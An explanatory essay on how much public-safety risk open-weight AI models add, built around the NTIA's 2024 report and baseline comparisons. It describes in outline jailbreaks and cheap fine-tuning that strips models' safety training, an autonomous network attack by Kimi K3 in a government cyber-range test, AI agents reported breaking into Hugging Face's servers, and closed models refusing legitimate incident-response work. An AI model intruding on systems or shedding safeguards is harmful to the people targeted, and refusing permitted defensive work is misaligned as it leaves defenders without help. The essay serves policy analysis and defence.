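# The public-safety risk added by open-weight AI models: why it is uncertain and what evidence would settle it

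## What is an open-weight model, and what does "marginal risk" mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether publishing the weights of powerful models makes the public less safe. In July 2024, a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, found the added risk difficult to assess on the evidence then available. It considered whether published weights might endanger the public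 by helping someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or carry out offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on other people's computers and networks.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations. A developer sets them by training the model on an enormous number of examples, while software adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The weights contain what the model has learned, and they are stored as a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

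People often call such models "open source", but they are usually less open than that term implies. Software is open source when others get everything they need to rebuild it, under a licence with very few restrictions. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found in its survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the description of training data that the standard definition requires. The difference matters little for public safety, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model.

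A model can also be partly open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access. They range from models that no outsider can use to models whose developers publish the weights, data and code without restrictions. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers but let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the customers' own examples. A developer can also give the weights to vetted researchers first and to everyone later.

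### What changes when the weights are public

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, a process called fine-tuning. It takes far less money, computing power and expertise than training a model from scratch, and the NTIA expected that difference to grow. Most people who fine-tune a model want it to perform better in their own language or trade. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and whoever does that can share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to make it themselves.

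Anyone can also run the model privately, on their own or rented machines. This lets a hospital process patient records without sending them to an outside company, but it keeps the developer from seeing what an attacker does with the model.

The largest open-weight models need hardware that few individuals own. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips even in its most compressed version, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Kimi K3 needs at least eight, and more for heavy use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Individuals can rent this hardware, but a rented data centre has an owner, and the NTIA thought that legal takedown requests would work better against large models for that reason. Smaller models are not limited in this way, and some capable ones now fit on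 a single data-centre chip.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can delete its copy of the files, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a real obstacle for casual users. Deletion does not stop a determined person, because people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

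Open-weight models are also harder to correct after release. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can restrict the service the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one, so the developer has to judge correctly before release whether the model is safe enough.

### Safeguards on closed and open models

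A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Some safeguards are part of the weights and others are part of the service around the model, so publishing the weights affects them differently.

| Safeguard | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The developer leaves dangerous material out of training, so the model never learns it | The gap in knowledge remains, but others can try to fill it by further training |
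| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Others can train the refusals away |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate software blocks dangerous questions and answers | Whoever runs the model can leave the filters out |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer looks for misuse and shuts out the people responsible | The developer cannot see private use and has no accounts to close |
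| Updates | The developer repairs a weakness for all users at once | Users can keep the old version |

In 2026, Anthropic gave an example of the service-level measures for its closed Claude models. It said it had banned and reported accounts that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and had used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because every request to Claude passes through a system it oversees.

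Safeguards on closed models also fail. Users get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering, and sometimes through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made progress against such attacks but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the public therefore loses imperfect protection, and the size of the loss depends on how well the safeguards worked.

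Refusals and filters offer little protection on open-weight models. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on these models are "effectively meaningless", but that is too strong for filtered training data, because adding knowledge to a model is harder than stopping it from refusing. According to Bengio and colleagues, data filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

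Moonshot used this method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reported that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and exercises. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the published model scored 81 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the filtering. The filtering reduced this ability, but the model kept most of it.

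### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, is the most capable open-weight model. It ranks first in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 follow in that order. All four are Chinese. The strongest American model is Amazon's Ergo.

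These models are close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests into one score. On 3 December it put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Ergo at 323, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, or about three and six months behind the closed frontier, respectively. On some tasks there is almost no gap. In Moonshot's own tests, summarised in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computing tasks, compared with 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Ergo trails both of those closed models on Amazon's internal software-engineering test.

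The licences for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both let people modify and redistribute the models, and Amazon's licence for Ergo adds an acceptable use policy. Such terms constrain companies that have something to lose by breaking them, but the NTIA observed that they can be hard to enforce, and a person planning a crime has little reason to follow them.

### Marginal risk

A powerful model can be dangerous in itself while its publication adds almost nothing to the danger, because criminals could already get the same help elsewhere. The idea of marginal risk separates the two. The NTIA defined it as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce, compared with closed models or with other technologies. As a subtraction:

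*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release*

Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model's release and the risk without it. The world without the release is harder to picture. It still contains search engines, textbooks, closed models with imperfect safeguards and every open-weight model already in circulation. Analysts call their chosen point of comparison the baseline, and the estimated marginal risk can change a good deal with that choice. The NTIA's definition compares the release with closed models, other technology and weights that are already public.

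Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious attack in a given year is 1 per cent if a developer keeps its model closed and 1.2 per cent if it publishes the weights. The marginal risk is the difference, 0.2 percentage points, which may seem tolerable given the benefits. But if ten successive releases each add that much, the yearly chance triples to 3 per cent, even though no single release adds much. Bengio and colleagues warn of this build-up. The NTIA also warned against treating a low marginal risk as permission to release a model, since the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

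The result can also be negative. If a release helps defenders more than attackers, the world with it is the safer one.

### Capability, uplift and harm

Researchers can't directly observe either quantity in that subtraction, so they measure other things that give evidence about them. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from mistaking one of these measurements for another.

Capability is what a model can do in a test. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance on a task that comes from having access to a model:

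*uplift = performance with the model − performance without it*

Harm is the resulting damage to people, property or institutions. A very capable model may give little uplift, for instance because its users are experts who already know the material or beginners who cannot tell its good advice from its bad. A large uplift may also lead to no harm if nobody with bad intentions uses it, or if defences hold.

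In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 on a cyber range, a simulated company network of about twenty machines (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also ran the most capable closed American models with their safeguards switched off, and those models averaged 28.5 steps.

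The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it a way in. This is a serious finding about capability, but the test did not measure uplift or harm. Uplift would depend on the attacker. A professional criminal with good tools might gain only speed, while an amateur might gain an ability he never had, or might fail to get the model running. The harm is uncertain because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had made sure that a path through it existed.

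Timing can matter as much as a model's skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report on a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The damage this ability does depends on how long users wait for the update and whether anyone attacks in the meantime.

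In biology, a model's capabilities are further removed from actual harm. A model may answer expert questions about viruses correctly, but an untrained person still has to obtain materials and succeed at laboratory work. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, systems that detect outbreaks early, and stocks of vaccines and medicines can also prevent or limit harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results were a reason for caution, but they did not establish that the models would provide such help.

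Uplift also differs from marginal risk. An experiment might find that a model helps beginners far more than an internet search does. But if anyone can get the same help from a closed model by spending an afternoon jailbreaking it, publishing the first model's weights adds much less risk than that finding seems to imply.

### Benefits for defence and research

The NTIA applied the same comparison to benefits, and a decision about release has to weigh the added benefits against the added risks. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies look for a model's weaknesses and test ways to make it safer, although Bengio and colleagues caution that wider scrutiny does not guarantee that anyone will find the flaws. Defenders also gain a tool that no supplier can switch off. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight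 models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Special access to a closed model might have worked as well, but Hugging Face could use the open models without permission. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in an open letter not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

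## Why did the NTIA call the marginal risk unclear?

The signatories of the 2026 open letter and their critics were arguing over a question the US government had examined two years earlier. The NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that nobody yet had the evidence to answer it, and gave separate reasons for weapons and for cyberattacks. The agency also thought that the usual way of studying AI models would keep producing evidence too late.

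### From executive order to report

The NTIA's work began with an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. One section covered models whose weights are public. The White House expected "substantial benefits to innovation" from them but also serious security risks, because users could remove the safeguards. Biden gave the Commerce Department, which includes the NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and report back with recommendations.

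His order applied to "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, and a dual-use one can serve harmful ends as well as peaceful ones. To fit the definition, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The NTIA pointed out that the size requirement left many capable open models outside its remit because they had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion, beat the company's older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

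On 26 February 2024 the agency published its questions in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and gave the public 30 days to respond. It asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software, a comparison that later shaped the report. It also asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights once they are public.

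The NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have very different interests, but all wanted the government to consider marginal risk. Their agreement on that method did not settle how large the risk was. Databricks, a data and AI company, wrote that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks, even for the most advanced models. GitHub, which hosts software code, saw no evidence that would justify restrictions. A working group on AI policy wanted the government to pay for research to measure the risk.

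The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. Fortune (2024) described it as the government's first report on a debate that divided the industry, with OpenAI favouring closed models and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg lobbying for open ones.

### Three conditions for a marginal risk

The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

1. The risk is greater for dual-use foundation models with public weights than for those with closed weights.
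2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as smaller ones.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the risk from open-weight models that are already public.

Suppose a developer is about to publish an open-weight model that gives expert advice on a hazardous chemical process. The risk fails the first condition if a closed model gives the same advice just as readily, the second if people can get it from a search engine or a small model, and the third if they can get it from last year's open-weight model. The release adds to the danger only if none of these alternatives offers the same help.

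The agency chose this test to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added the third condition because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on unreleased models. That condition matters less for other policies, such as controls on laboratory materials, which could reduce the danger from models already released.

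The conditions are hard to test because an evaluator would need to compare the new model with closed models, older open models, smaller models and ordinary search on the same task. An evaluator advising on a future release would also need to learn what the model can do before anyone outside the company has used it.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The NTIA saw two ways open weights could help someone make such a weapon. More people would have a capable model they could alter, including people who could not get around a closed model's safeguards. They could also share altered copies, with instructions, without the developer's knowledge. Nobody had made the comparisons needed to tell how much this would add to the danger.

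The NTIA could not tell how large the difference between jailbreaking a closed model and modifying an open one would be for future models. It had evidence that modifying an open model was cheap, since researchers had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. But people were also jailbreaking closed models, sometimes with instructions they had found online. The agency thought the size of the difference might depend on the model's size, the type of system and the user's expertise.

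Open models can also make closed ones less safe, which makes the comparison even harder. The NTIA noted that a jailbreak discovered on Llama 2 also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude. Some of the risk an evaluator finds in a closed model may therefore come from earlier open releases, and including it in the closed-model baseline would understate the risk that open weights add.

The agency also said it was unclear how much a model adds to an internet search, yet it stated in the same chapter that no then-current model, open or closed, offered uplift on CBRN tasks over information on the internet. That statement described the models of mid-2024, and researchers have since run new trials to measure uplift.

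Even in 2024 the statement was more confident than the evidence allowed. In its endnotes on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the NTIA repeatedly cited one study, a RAND Corporation exercise on AI and large-scale biological attacks. One study of biological attacks is weak evidence for a claim about every model and all four kinds of weapon. The agency warned that earlier evaluations might not cover all the relevant models, and it asked future researchers to treat the four CBRN risks separately. It also expected that the position could change with models that were trained on confidential or specially selected data, or that were much better at multi-step reasoning.

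An endnote to the same statement names AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a possible exception. AlphaFold is a biological design tool, a type of AI that works with molecules or genetic sequences. The NTIA treated these tools as a distinct problem because they can create new information, while a language model mostly passes on what is already available. Many are also far too small to fit Biden's definition, but the agency thought capable ones deserved attention at any size.

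The Johns Hopkins center noted that less than a month after the publication of Evo, a model trained on genetic data, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. It argued that even if a developer leaves dangerous abilities out of an open model, other people can try to add them.

Information may not be the main obstacle, since making a weapon also takes equipment and practical skill. The NTIA added that the risk depends on how easily people can get the materials, whether they have a reason to try, and how well existing prohibitions work. If these barriers hold, even a large gain in knowledge may add little risk. But a model that coaches a beginner through laboratory work could lower the skill barrier too, and some experts had told the agency that models were becoming better laboratory assistants.

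### Offensive cyber operations

A cyberattacker needs no laboratory, so physical barriers give much less protection. The NTIA said attackers might use open models to send phishing messages (which trick people into giving away passwords or money), imitate voices, write malicious software, find and exploit software flaws, and attack other AI models. It worried that the volume of attacks could overwhelm law enforcement. Here too, it could not say how much of this would be new.

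Many hacking tools were already free. Security testers use Metasploit, a toolkit that anyone can download, to imitate attacks on networks they have permission to test, but criminals can use it for real attacks. Tools like this had been reaching less skilled attackers for years, and the NTIA thought AI models might continue that trend without drastically changing it.

The NTIA also doubted that attackers would bother to switch, because a hacker whose methods work may not want to spend time and money rebuilding them around a model. However, the security company CrowdStrike had reported that criminals used Llama 2. The NTIA wrote in its main text that the model "may have helped" them obtain employees' login details, but left out the "may" in an endnote.

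OpenAI told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to cut off state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public. The agency accepted that control over the service had helped, but noted that the hackers had been using closed models, which suggested that some attackers might prefer them even when open ones are available. If so, keeping weights private would reduce the risk less than OpenAI's example implies.

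The effect also varies with the type of attack and the attacker's skill, so an average across all attacks would hide important differences. The NTIA relied on the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had judged in January 2024 that finding and exploiting software flaws would depend on human experts in the near term. Any limited gain would therefore go mainly to attackers who were already capable. Fine-tuning might favour the same people, since regular attackers have the most data to train on. The NTIA expected a more immediate effect on phishing, which it thought might be the largest near-term risk.

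This part of the reasoning holds up less well now. In 2024, people adopting a model had to fit it into a process that a skilled person still had to run. In the 2026 cyber-range test, Kimi K3 once carried out the whole attack by itself. Someone adopting a model that can do that needs much less skill.

### Evidence that may come too late

Most researchers can study a model only after its developer has released it, so better studies alone would not have solved the problem. Results from one model provide a baseline for judging the next, but the next may have abilities that the earlier one lacked. The NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might therefore appear only after the weights had been released.

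The NTIA thought that quantifying the marginal risk would be "extremely difficult" even with a perfect forecast of a model's performance, because capability is only part of what determines harm.

The agency's partial answer was to look for leading indicators, or early signs of a future risk. The most useful was the performance of closed models. Open models tend to match them within months or years, so a dangerous ability in a closed model today is likely to appear in an open one later. The agency called this delay the "policymaking runway". It expected the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to examine leading models before and after release.

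The NTIA also treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to restrict releases. It argued that if the government prohibited them now, researchers would lose the chance to learn more about the technology. This argument is convincing for models of modest ability, because outsiders can learn a good deal from a release at little risk. It is weaker for a model that might be the first to cause serious harm, because researchers would learn of the danger only after the release could no longer be undone.

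### Collect, evaluate, act

The agency weighed three policies. Restricting weights might keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states, but it could slow safety research, drive investment abroad and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters also argued that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. Leaving developers alone, or promoting openness, would spare them costs but make it harder for the government to understand the risks as they emerged. The NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* favoured the third policy, monitoring, with the option to restrict some models later.

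The government would first collect evidence by standardising tests, paying for research, and requiring audits of some closed models where the law allowed. For each risk, it would track one or more indicators. These could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on the outside world, or social, such as the availability of a material that a weapon requires. Officials would then evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with thresholds. The NTIA wanted them to consider a model's training data, range of tasks and number of users as well as its size.

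If a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government would consider acting. It could require a licence before release or forbid the publication of certain weights. It could instead restrict dangerous materials or encourage better phishing filters. The NTIA thought that measures like these last two would in many cases reduce risk more effectively than controls on the model. It also admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

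The NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. In practice this favoured release, because developers could keep publishing models while the government gathered evidence. In a press release from the NTIA (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the report a roadmap for American leadership "by embracing openness".

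### The monitoring template

In an appendix, the NTIA worked through an example of how officials might reach a decision. The risk in the example is that AI models enable more people to make a weapon, and in smaller teams, making an attack by somebody inside the country more likely. The two indicators are the level of education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and where that person can get the materials.

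Each combination leads to one or more possible responses. In the table below, "models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for particular classes of model. "Materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models on sensitive data, such as biological data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
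|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
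| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose testers find that a model helps only people with doctorates, who must still buy materials from heavily regulated suppliers. The government does nothing. A later model enables someone with a master's degree to use materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. In this example from the NTIA, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If a model enables an average person but the materials are heavily regulated, the only option in the grid is to restrict models, presumably because the materials are already tightly controlled.

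The agency offered the grid as an illustration and did not propose thresholds. It left the hardest judgement to experts, who would have to decide when a model "enables" somebody. The grid does not specify how often a person must succeed, or how testers could find this out without letting anyone make a weapon.

The grid also does not isolate marginal risk. A closed model could by itself put a weapon within an average person's reach, which may be why the first response restricts both open and closed models. Officials would still need the comparisons missing in 2024 to find out whether restricting open weights alone would help. The NTIA gave no equivalent grid for cyberattacks, which require no controlled materials.

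### After the executive order

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), he also told two senior advisers to review agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Three days later he signed another order, on American leadership in AI. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), that order directed his advisers to identify actions under Biden's order that might conflict with the new policy.

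The revocation did not name the NTIA's report. The report contained recommendations but no binding rules, so it had no legal force to revoke, and it remains on the agency's website. The monitoring plan was more vulnerable because it depended on later officials to carry it out. It is unclear whether any agency ever created the proposed indicators and thresholds.

In July 2025 the new administration moved towards promoting openness, a policy the NTIA had considered but not chosen. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* praised open models for their value to startups, academic researchers and organisations with sensitive data. FedScoop quoted its position that the decision to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan also gave the NTIA the job of bringing interested groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, according to the Open Source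 Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

Some of the evidence-gathering continued elsewhere. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, was one of the two bodies that tested Kimi K3. In June 2026 Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Scientific American, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). These assessments could provide some evidence in time to affect a release, but compliance is voluntary and the developers of the strongest open-weight models are in China.

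## Added compared with what?

People can agree on what a new open-weight model can do and still disagree about how much risk its release adds, because they are comparing it with different things. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues reported that an open language model could produce accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Other researchers pointed out that such information was already on the internet. Both can be true, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) used this example to explain why researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions. The paper also proposed a standard way to analyse the added risk.

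Their paper appeared the day after the NTIA published its questions, and the agency later cited it. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but others worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

### Six steps from threat to added risk

The framework adapts threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out in advance who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time, such as phishing, and works through six steps:

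1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the likely attackers, their resources and their methods, since a lone criminal and a government agency would run different phishing campaigns.
2. Describe the existing risk. Phishing did a certain amount of damage before anyone released an open model.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services already filter out many phishing messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.
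4. Look for evidence of added risk. A test might show that messages written with an open model get past the filters more often than the messages criminals could already produce.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk. Email companies might use AI models to improve their filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The conclusion may depend on how fast models improve, what they cost to run and how quickly criminals take them up.

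The evidence in step 4 means little without the baseline from steps 2 and 3. Step 5 has no counterpart in the NTIA's three conditions, but it matters because a new risk may be short-lived if it is easy to defend against.

Kapoor and colleagues also allow for hypothetical baselines, such as a world in which the developer had offered the same model only through an API. They warn against assuming that this closed version would be safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

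The framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh added risks against added benefits, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that people have anticipated.

### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse they had found in the literature on open models. All were incomplete except the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material.

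The gaps were large in the two studies closest to the NTIA's concerns: the work on pandemic viruses by Gopal and colleagues, and a 2023 report by Seger and colleagues that covered malicious software among several other risks.

| Step | Gopal and colleagues, on pandemic viruses | Seger and colleagues, on malicious software |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear: untrained people obtain and make a dangerous virus | Very broad, with no particular attackers |
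| Existing risk | No account of how such people might do this without a model | No account of how common or harmful these attacks already were |
| Existing defences | Some, such as immunity to past viruses, but no mention of controls on materials | Some, such as rewards for reporting software flaws, with little on how well they work |
| Evidence of added risk | No comparison with the internet or with jailbroken closed models | No comparison with the internet or with jailbroken closed models |
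| Ease of defence | Proposals for legal liability and insurance, without evidence that they would work | A brief discussion, with no estimate of how far defences would reduce the added risk |
| Assumptions | No analysis of how future models, or information online, would change the result | No statement of the resources that the most worrying attackers have |

Hazell's 2023 study of phishing was clearer about the attackers, but it did not examine whether messages written by a model would get past the protections in email services and operating systems.

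Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps do not make the studies wrong. Studies could be included without comparing open models with anything else, and one study per topic is a small sample. Still, the biological and cyber studies cannot show how much risk open models add, because they lack the necessary comparison.

The paper also applies the steps to the automated search for software flaws, and judges the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had free tools for the job, and the paper reports no known evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. The developer of a closed model would also struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same thing. In the paper's own test, ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both found a known flaw in a piece of code.

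That judgement depended on stated assumptions, including that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The 2026 tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 put this assumption in doubt, so the low estimate needs fresh evidence.

The framework can also lead to a finding of considerable marginal risk, as it did for open image models, which people had already used to make sexual images of others without their consent.

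More than two years later, good comparisons are still rare. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

### Three subtractions

Each of the NTIA's three conditions compares a new open-weight model with a different alternative, so each amounts to a subtraction:

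*added risk over closed models = risk with the new open model − risk with closed models*

*added risk over other technology = risk with the new open model − risk with search engines, smaller models and other tools*

*added risk over earlier releases = risk with the new open model − risk with open models already public*

The following figures are invented. Suppose an attacker succeeds 5 per cent of the time with the new open model. The table shows how often he would succeed with each alternative. The figure for the closed model assumes it is deployed with its safeguards on, and allows for the chance that he gets around them.

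| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new open model | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 2% | 5% | 3 percentage points |
| Best existing open model | 3% | 5% | 2 percentage points |
| Closed model as deployed | 4% | 5% | 1 percentage point |

Using the same data and correct arithmetic, a critic of the release could say that it makes the attacker two and a half times as likely to succeed as he would be with a search engine, while a supporter could say that it adds only one percentage point to his chance of success with a closed model.

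The right baseline for predicting a release's effect is whatever the attacker would otherwise have used. If he can use all of these tools and picks the best, his alternative is the closed model, and the release adds 1 point. If he avoids closed models because the developer might report him, his alternative is the older open model, and the release adds 2 points.

A real population would contain both kinds of attacker. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt, and without the release 700 would use the closed model and 300 the older open one. If 28 of the 700 and 9 of the 300 would succeed, the total without the release is 37. If everyone switches to the new model after the release, 50 succeed. The release therefore adds 13 successful attacks, raising the average success rate by 1.3 percentage points. To calculate this for a real population, an analyst would need to know which models attackers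 prefer as well as what the models can do.

The baseline can also change while the new model stays the same. If the closed developer improves its safeguards and cuts the attacker's success rate from 4 to 2.5 per cent, the open model's added risk over closed models rises from 1 point to 2.5. But the attacker can then use the older open model instead and succeed 3 per cent of the time. Open models already in circulation therefore limit how much better safeguards on closed models can reduce the risk.

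Few tests make all three comparisons. OpenAI made two of them in 2025, when it tested its gpt-oss models against a closed model and other open models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). An experiment with human participants would need a separate group for each baseline.

### Fine-tuning services and the closed baseline

Some defenders of open weights argue that closed models are nearly as easy to misuse, so releasing weights would add very little risk. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) bases this argument on fine-tuning services. He cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to undermine the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on the open model Llama 2. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights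 does not fix the more fundamental weakness.

In the invented example, he argues that the closed model's 4 per cent should be closer to 5. The experiment supports some increase, but it does not show that the two kinds of model are equally risky, because the trained refusals it defeated are only one of a closed model's safeguards. A developer that offers fine-tuning can also inspect customers' training examples, and can still use filters and ban accounts.

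The NTIA recognised in 2024 that people could get past a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, but still thought open models had significantly fewer safeguards overall. Although it opposes holding open models back, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts that, all else being equal, an open model is more susceptible to misuse than its closed equivalent.

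Gomes's argument works better as a criticism of careless closed services. A company that let anyone fine-tune its best model without checks would remove much of the difference between closed and open models, but it could restore that difference by adding checks.

Gomes also argues that restrictions drive people towards tools that nobody monitors. His evidence includes a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI services. This shows that some people ignore bans, but office workers who break a company rule are a poor guide to how people planning an attack would behave.

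### How small additions accumulate

Each published open-weight model can become part of the baseline for the next, so whether a rule catches risk that builds up over successive releases depends on the baseline it uses.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker using internet search succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and that each of ten successive open models raises that rate by half a percentage point. Suppose also that a rule forbids any release that adds more than 1 point.

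| Latest open model | Attacker's success | Added over the previous step | Added over internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – |
| Release 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Release 2 | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Release 3 | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Release 5 | 4.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Release 10 | 7.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

If officials compare each model with the one before, all ten pass, even though by the end the attacker succeeds three and a half times as often as he did at the start. If they compare each model with internet search, the third release breaks the rule. A developer who published the tenth model without releasing the intermediate models would break the rule under either baseline, although the public would end up facing the same risk as after the gradual releases.

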